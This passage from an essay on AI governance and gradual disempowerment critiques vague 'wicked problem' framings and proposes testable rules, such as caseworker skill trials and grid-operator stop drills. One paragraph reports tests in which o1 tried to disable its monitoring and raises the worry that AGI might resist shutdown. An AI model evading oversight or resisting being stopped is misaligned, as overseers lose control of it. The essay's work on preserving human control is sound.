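A national benefits agency could run the whole cycle on one kind of decision. Suppose 80 local offices assess its disability claims, each with ten caseworkers and 4,000 claims a year. A new AI system can recommend a decision on every claim, which would let five caseworkers do the work of ten.

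The agency, the caseworkers' union and disability groups start with two goals. Staff should remain able to decide claims well without AI, and claimants should be able to get a mistake corrected quickly. A lottery then assigns 20 offices to each of four methods.

| Method | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Sign-off | The AI recommends a decision, and a caseworker approves or changes it |
| Decide first | The same, but on one claim in five the caseworker decides before seeing the recommendation |
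| Human refusals | The AI can grant a claim alone, and a caseworker decides all the others |
| No AI | Caseworkers decide every claim unaided |

The lottery gives offices less freedom than Sabel and Zeitlin's second step would, though they would still decide how to train people and organise the work. But if offices chose their own methods, the best-run ones might all pick the same one, and nobody could tell whether the method or the management explained their results.

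Before the trial and every six months during it, each office decides 100 old claims with the AI switched off. A panel of experienced assessors has already decided the same claims, and the measured outcome is the percentage on which the office agrees with the panel. This gives each method 2,000 test decisions per round, enough to detect a difference of roughly six percentage points but probably not a difference of two points. The agency also records costs, waiting times and how long it takes to correct a mistake.

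For peer review, the agency publishes the scores, and caseworkers visit offices that use other methods. A low-scoring office has to say what it will change and which office it learned the change from.

Two years after the start, a board representing the agency, the union, disability groups and independent auditors meets in public to review the trials. Under rules set in advance, any AI method that scores at least six points below the offices without AI will end. Offices may then choose among the remaining methods. The board can also revise the goals, for example if staff do well on the tests but claimants still wait months for a correction.

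Under the fallback rule, an office loses the AI system if it fails to report or scores below 75% twice in a row. If the board has made no decision three months after the review date, every office loses it. The agency would then face higher costs, the supplier would lose income and claimants would wait longer. The union might welcome the extra work for its members and be tempted to stall, so the auditors would cast the vote of any board member that refused to take part. The agency would also pay claimants a temporary benefit after 60 days, because they shouldn't suffer for other people's delays.

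The threat is believable only if the offices could work without AI. If each caseworker can decide 400 claims a year unaided, an office that had cut its staff to five could handle only half of its 4,000 claims. The rules would therefore require every office to keep at least eight caseworkers, who could handle 3,200. At $60,000 each, the three extra caseworkers in each of the 60 offices with AI would cost $10.8 million a year, or $45 per claim. The extra caseworkers could spend their spare time on home visits and complicated cases.

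### Slow harms, private data and permanent mistakes

A two-year review can miss a slow decline. If signing off AI recommendations lowered caseworkers' accuracy by one point a year, the drop would probably be too small to detect at the first review, but it would reach ten points after a decade. The agency should therefore keep some offices without AI for at least ten years and compare the other offices' scores with theirs, as well as with scores from the previous review. It should also test new recruits separately, because they would never have learned to work unaided.

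Some harm may also appear where nobody is measuring. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that regulation often moves harm to places with weaker monitoring. Paz offers no new data, but the switch to hydrofluorocarbons fits the argument. In the benefits trial, caseworkers might keep their skills while the ministry let AI write the eligibility rules they applied. The board would need members free to raise problems that the agreed measures don't cover.

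Large AI companies pose a different difficulty because they hold much of the information a review needs. Chemical producers had a similar advantage, but the Montreal committees could also learn from the industries that used the chemicals. A benefits agency could inform reviewers in the same way if its contract gives it the AI system's records and lets outsiders study them. The fallback rule can also help, because an office whose supplier withheld the records would have failed to report.

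This works much less well for what AI companies do internally, where they have no outside customer to consult. The Commission itself supervises general-purpose models, so national regulators have little chance to compare methods. Buscemi and colleagues doubt that the same kind of learning can happen without national regulators.

De Burca and colleagues say the cycle is unlikely to work well where, among other circumstances, mistakes could do serious and irreversible harm. A country shouldn't run a trial that lets AI systems own property or dismisses the last people who can assess a claim, because a bad result could leave it unable to end the trial. Even in a reversible trial, a person wrongly refused a benefit might lose their home before the review. Quick appeals would reduce this danger but not remove it.

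The fallback rule may become harder to use as AI improves. If the system made half as many mistakes as caseworkers, switching it off would harm the claimants the rule is meant to protect, so ministers would hesitate. The board could then adopt a penalty that falls only on those who failed to cooperate, such as withholding part of the supplier's fee or freezing the agency's budget for new software.

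## When these ideas excuse vague proposals

Under the rules of the benefits trial, every office would know in advance which scores would make it lose the AI system. But many proposals that draw on the same ideas commit nobody to anything. They recommend governance that is flexible, adaptive or polycentric, and when someone asks what should happen, their supporters can reply that the problem is too wicked for a precise plan. Several scholars now doubt that "wicked problem" is a useful term.

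### What critics say about the term

Rittel and Webber's article was slow to catch on. Until about 2001, fewer than ten academic papers a year mentioned wicked problems, but by 2017 more than 200 did. Arrhenius and Roussos (2025), in *De lömska lömska problemen*, note that writers have applied the term to plastic pollution, biodiversity loss and the covid-19 pandemic. Others have applied it to corporate strategy and software design.

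Levin and colleagues write that wicked problems "arguably describe most policy problems". If so, calling a problem wicked gives a government no reason to handle it differently from most others.

In *The wicked, wicked problems*, an English account of their argument, Arrhenius and Roussos object that the ten properties are a mixture of truisms, features of decisions in general, and confused points. Depending on how broadly the properties are read, either every social problem is wicked or almost none is. Other scholars have proposed shorter definitions, many of them with hundreds of citations, so readers often can't tell what "wicked" means.

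They also think Rittel and Webber had a misleading picture of science. Natural scientists face ill-defined problems too. Climate modellers disagree about how much the planet will eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubles, and their answers have large political consequences. Social scientists can test policies better than Rittel and Webber expected. Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee, for example, shared the 2019 Nobel memorial prize in economics for field experiments on reducing poverty.

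The experiments are good evidence that science can help with social problems, but weaker evidence that such problems have a final solution. An experiment can show that one programme raises incomes without showing how to end poverty. For gradual disempowerment, a trial could likewise show which rule keeps caseworkers competent, but not whether a whole society will keep its influence.

Turnbull and Hoppe (2019), in *Problematizing ‘wickedness’*, reject the concept of wicked problems altogether and argue that policy scholars already had better accounts of public problems before 1973. They prefer to ask how far apart people are politically. They argue that a problem is hardest when people keep their distance and can't reach even partial answers, and that action becomes possible once people can reach them. For instance, a bank and a union might never agree about who should own AI, but they might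 agree that everyone refused a loan should get a reason.

This is more useful to a negotiator than a list of ten properties, because people can reduce political distance. But it leaves out part of the difficulty with gradual disempowerment. Even if every government and company agreed to protect human influence, they would still have no good way to measure it.

The term "wicked problem" may appeal to people partly because of the remedies they attach to it. Rittel and Webber explained at length why expert plans fail but wrote little about what to do instead. In *Weaknesses of wickedness*, Noordegraaf, Douglas and colleagues (2019) observe that later theory connects uncertain, political issues with "hopeful strategies" for strengthening networks, trust and learning. The political scientist Guy Peters has noticed that some people instead assume a wicked problem needs forceful action from the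 centre. Because people have used the label to recommend opposite remedies, the label alone can't justify either.

### How experts rate policy problems

If wicked problems are a distinct class, experts should be able to recognise them. Peters and Tarpey (2019), in *Are wicked problems really so wicked?*, surveyed policy experts, who saw few problems, if any, as having all the attributes on the list.

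In an earlier pilot, Peters used an international expert survey at the University of Gothenburg to ask respondents how wicked, or at least how difficult to manage, they considered environmental problems, social policy problems and policymaking in general. The average ratings were around 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, only slightly above the midpoint. The experts rated environmental problems as no more wicked than social ones, although much of the literature uses climate change as the standard example of a wicked problem. Their answers also differed little between world regions.

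The pilot used very general questions, and some experts may have rated only how difficult the problems were. Peters therefore suggested that a larger survey define "wicked problem" for half of the respondents but not for the rest, to see whether the definition changed their answers. Surveys like these measure opinions, and experts can be wrong. But the results suggest that people who use the term loosely are not describing a class of problems that specialists readily recognise.

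Peters counts a problem as wicked only if it has all ten properties, and admits having once stretched the term to cover food policy. The basic question in food policy, how to grow enough safe and nutritious food for a rising population, is fairly clear, and people would recognise success if everyone had enough to eat. Peters accepts that somebody who cares mainly about genetically modified crops or local farming might disagree, and calls for clear rules for deciding when a problem has the ten properties.

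By this strict standard, gradual disempowerment would not be wicked, because three of the ten properties fit it only in part, though a looser standard would include it. The choice of standard doesn't change what a benefits agency should do about its caseworkers. As Peters and Tarpey also conclude, the individual properties are more useful than the number that fit. For example, the agency should be careful about dismissing caseworkers because a profession is hard to rebuild once its members have been dismissed.

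### The excuse as an argument

Someone who uses wickedness to defend a vague proposal relies on an argument like this:

1. Gradual disempowerment is a wicked problem.
2. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation.
3. Nobody can reasonably demand a specific measure until a problem has a definitive formulation.
4. Therefore, nobody can reasonably demand a specific measure against gradual disempowerment.

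The first two premises are acceptable on a loose definition of "wicked", but the third is false. A provisional formulation of the problem is enough to specify a measure and judge it. For example, when doctors treat a serious infection before the laboratory has identified the bacteria, they choose an antibiotic that works against the likely causes, check the patient after two days, and change the drug if the fever persists or the test results point to a different cause.

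In the same way, an agency can define the problem as "our caseworkers are losing the ability to decide claims without AI". This leaves open whether a small elite would keep its power and whether disempowerment is part of the alignment problem. The agency would still know what to test, and a fall in the scores would count against its current method. If the caseworkers kept their skills but the public lost influence in some other way, the agency would learn that its definition was too narrow.

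Rittel and Webber's own reasoning also counts against the third premise. If planners learn which facts matter only by considering particular solutions, they have to propose something specific before the problem can become clear.

The argument is also too broad. If most policy problems are wicked, as Levin and colleagues suggest, it would mean that nobody could demand a specific measure against street crime or bad schools. Yet voters regularly ask how many police officers a mayor will hire, and they can judge the answer without a complete theory of crime.

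Early results can count against a policy even if nobody can ever know all its consequences. A training scheme whose trainees can't find a planted error after three years has gone wrong, even though its effects on the profession may take 30 years to appear. Supporters of a policy may also use the lack of an ultimate test as an excuse to dismiss early failures like this one.

Vagueness also lets planners escape the liability that Rittel and Webber described in their last property of wicked problems. An official who promises only to "remain responsive" can't easily be wrong, so nobody can hold them responsible.

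### When "polycentric" and "adaptive" describe anything

Like "wicked", "polycentric" can be used to excuse a vague proposal. Suppose 40 countries have no limits on delegation to AI because each government independently decided to do nothing. If some of the governments read one another's reports and all belong to the United Nations, a spokesperson could generously call this polycentric governance, with many centres, mutual adjustment and shared rules. But the countries would have the same lack of limits if none of the governments had ever considered the question.

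The requirement to be "adaptive" is even easier to satisfy. A ministry that has left its policy alone for five years can say it is monitoring developments and will adapt when necessary. Any later change would count as adapting, and if the ministry makes none, it can say that none was needed. Liberia's timber agreement was adaptive in this sense, since the parties kept missing deadlines and setting new ones.

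Calling a system polycentric or a policy adaptive is informative when people say what would make the description false. Someone who calls a system polycentric should be able to name its centres, a rule that binds them all, and a decision that one centre changed because of another. If health regulators in ten countries share reports of AI errors, for example, there should be a case where a report from one country led another to restrict a system. Someone who calls a policy adaptive should be able to say what evidence would change it, who would change it, and by what date they must review the evidence.

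### Five questions for a proposal

A short test can separate a proposal that somebody could carry out from one that only expresses a hope:

1. **Who acts?** "Society" and "policymakers" are too broad. A named type of body, such as a bank regulator, is enough.
2. **With what power?** The body needs a law, a budget, a licence it can withdraw or some other means of getting its way.
3. **What changes?** Somebody should have to do something on Monday that they didn't have to do on Friday.
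4. **What would show failure?** There must be a result that supporters would accept as evidence against the proposal.
5. **What happens then?** Somebody has to lose a permission, change a method or end the policy.

A proposal can pass the test and still be bad. For example, "The police will arrest anyone who uses a chatbot, and parliament will repeal the law if chatbot use has not halved in a year" answers all five questions. The test only makes a proposal definite enough for people to argue about whether it is good.

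Doker recommends that regulators of AGI avoid rigid, predefined solutions and engage in continuous "seeking" through open-ended, iterative mechanisms that can evolve. Doker argues that no amount of prediction can fully anticipate AGI, which is probably true. But that is a reason to adopt rules that regulators can revise, and the recommendation as worded contains no rule. Doker also doesn't specify which body would run the mechanisms, what powers it would have, or what result would show that the seeking had failed.

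Doker is more precise about timing and in criticising other people's rules. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems, for example with a stop button, and a failed Californian bill would have required something similar. Doker considers both too optimistic because AGI might resist being switched off, and cites tests in which o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, tried to disable its monitoring in 5% of cases when its instructions conflicted with its developer's aims.

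This serious objection to stop buttons is possible only because the two laws were specific. Nobody could use a 5% failure rate to criticise the recommendation of continuous seeking, because a regulator who had sought for ten years without finding anything would still be following it.

A textbook on AI safety similarly ends its chapter on complex systems by describing AI safety as a wicked problem that is likely to need ongoing, coordinated efforts and flexible strategies. This is reasonable advice for a student who expects one clever proof to make AI safe, but as advice to a government it would fail all five questions, because a committee that met every month and decided nothing could claim to be making an ongoing, coordinated effort.

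*The Wicked Problem of AI Governance* (Gurumurthy and Chami, 2019) is a report on AI and development commissioned by the India office of the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung. Its title is compatible with almost any remedy. A government that wanted public ownership of its citizens' data could agree that AI governance is wicked, and so could a company that wanted the government to leave the data alone. To pass the test, a proposal for public ownership would have to name the data, the body that would hold it and the penalty for a company that refused to hand it over.

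Kulveit and colleagues appeal to complexity more than to wickedness. They suggest that research on "ecosystem alignment" could draw on systems ecology, institutional economics and complexity science. Academics are the obvious people to do this research, and they can begin without anyone's permission, but it is less clear what would change as a result or how anyone would know that the research had failed. A sociologist and an ecologist could each spend five years on ecosystem alignment and produce unrelated results.

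One of their other suggestions, "making institutions more robust to human obsolescence", only restates the goal. Another, a progressive tax on AI revenue, is much better because governments have the power to tax and companies would have to pay. It still lacks a way to tell whether it has failed, but a finance ministry could supply one. If the tax funds job subsidies, for example, the ministry could track the share of subsidised jobs that disappear within a year after the subsidy ends.

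### Rewriting one recommendation

Doker's call for open-ended, iterative regulation can pass the test without becoming rigid. Suppose 12 companies run a country's electricity networks, and all of them let AI systems switch power lines on and off. The energy regulator wants to be sure that people can still take over.

| Question | Original recommendation | Rewritten recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Unspecified regulators | The national energy regulator |
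| With what power? | Not stated | It can change or withdraw a company's licence |
| What changes? | Regulation becomes open-ended and iterative | Each company's staff face 20 surprise drills a year on a simulator, in which they must stop the AI and restore power by hand |
| What would show failure? | Not stated | Staff take more than ten minutes in three or more drills |
| What happens then? | Regulators keep seeking | The AI may only recommend switching, and a person must approve it, until the company passes 20 new drills |

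The regulator would keep the rule iterative by replacing the five easiest drills every January. Outside researchers could propose new drills based on recent failures in other countries. The drills would change with the technology, but the revision date and the penalty for failure would stay fixed.

People can also use the numbers to check whether the rule is fair. If a company's staff have a 5% chance of failing any one drill, the company has about an 8% chance of failing three or more out of 20. Among 12 companies this good, roughly one a year would lose its permission through bad luck. If the staff have a 20% chance of failing each drill, the company would lose its permission about 79% of the time. A regulator who considered this too harsh on good companies or too easy on bad ones could increase the number of drills.

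The rule has weaknesses. A simulator tests the staff, but it doesn't test whether a real AI system would resist being stopped, which is Doker's main worry. Companies might also keep one excellent team for the drills and neglect the rest of the staff, so the regulator would have to choose which shift took part. And the rule protects only one kind of human control, in one industry. But an engineer could point out any of these problems before the first drill, and the regulator could do something about them.

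### When it is right to stay vague

Some vagueness is justified, especially in early research. Kulveit and colleagues ask at what thresholds human influence becomes critically compromised. If a funder had insisted that they name a threshold before starting, they would have had to invent one. That would have tamed the problem too early, and other researchers might then have spent years measuring the wrong thing.

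A research proposal can answer the five questions more modestly. A team might plan to study 30 companies that handed decisions to AI and look for signs that appeared before their staff lost the ability to take over. The researchers could say in advance, without yet knowing what the signs were, that the project would fail if the signs did no better than chance at predicting what happened in another 30 companies. Ecosystem alignment could become a set of projects like this, though each would cover much less than the whole society that Kulveit and colleagues have in mind.

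False precision can also do harm. A minister who treated Sahoo's very uncertain estimate of 18 years until the point of no return as a deadline would sound more specific than one who admitted not knowing, but might put off action that was already urgent. Targets can also distort what people do. When English hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours, an unusual number of patients left the department just before the limit. Waits did get shorter, so the target was probably better than none, but staff made some decisions to meet the target rather than to help the patient.

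Calling a problem "wicked" can also make people wary of promised cures. Head, who worked with Alford on matching types of collaboration to types of problem, defends the idea on the LSE Impact Blog (2022). Head argues that technical issues can sometimes be settled quickly if people agree on the evidence and have few conflicts over values. Big problems that involve deep disagreement can be managed by governments but have no neat answers, so Head warns against quick fixes. If a software company offered a ministry a dashboard that would "solve" human oversight, an official who had read Rittel and Webber would have good reason to ask what it left out.

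Peters worries that when a government calls a problem wicked and stresses how important it is, it can also lead people to expect a solution. Few policy problems ever go away completely, so the government has set itself a target it can't meet, and its failure may weaken the public's trust. This is a good reason for governments to promise less, but their promises should still be specific enough for voters to tell whether they have been kept.

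A proposal can justifiably leave only particular questions open. Someone who leaves a question open for good reason can usually say why nobody can answer it yet, what evidence would help, who is collecting it, when they will report and what will happen in the meantime. For example, a health ministry might not know how many radiologists a country needs once AI reads most X-rays. It could pay for a three-year comparison of hospitals and forbid each hospital from cutting more than a tenth of its radiologists until the results came in. This limit would be a guess, but the ministry would say so and set a date for replacing it.

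An evasive proposal usually leaves every question open at once and sets no date for answering them. It also tends to suit whoever benefits from delay. A hospital company might say that the meaning of "human oversight" must evolve with the technology, while it continues to dismiss radiologists. The company could be right about the meaning, but one way to test its sincerity is to ask it to pause the dismissals until the question is answered.
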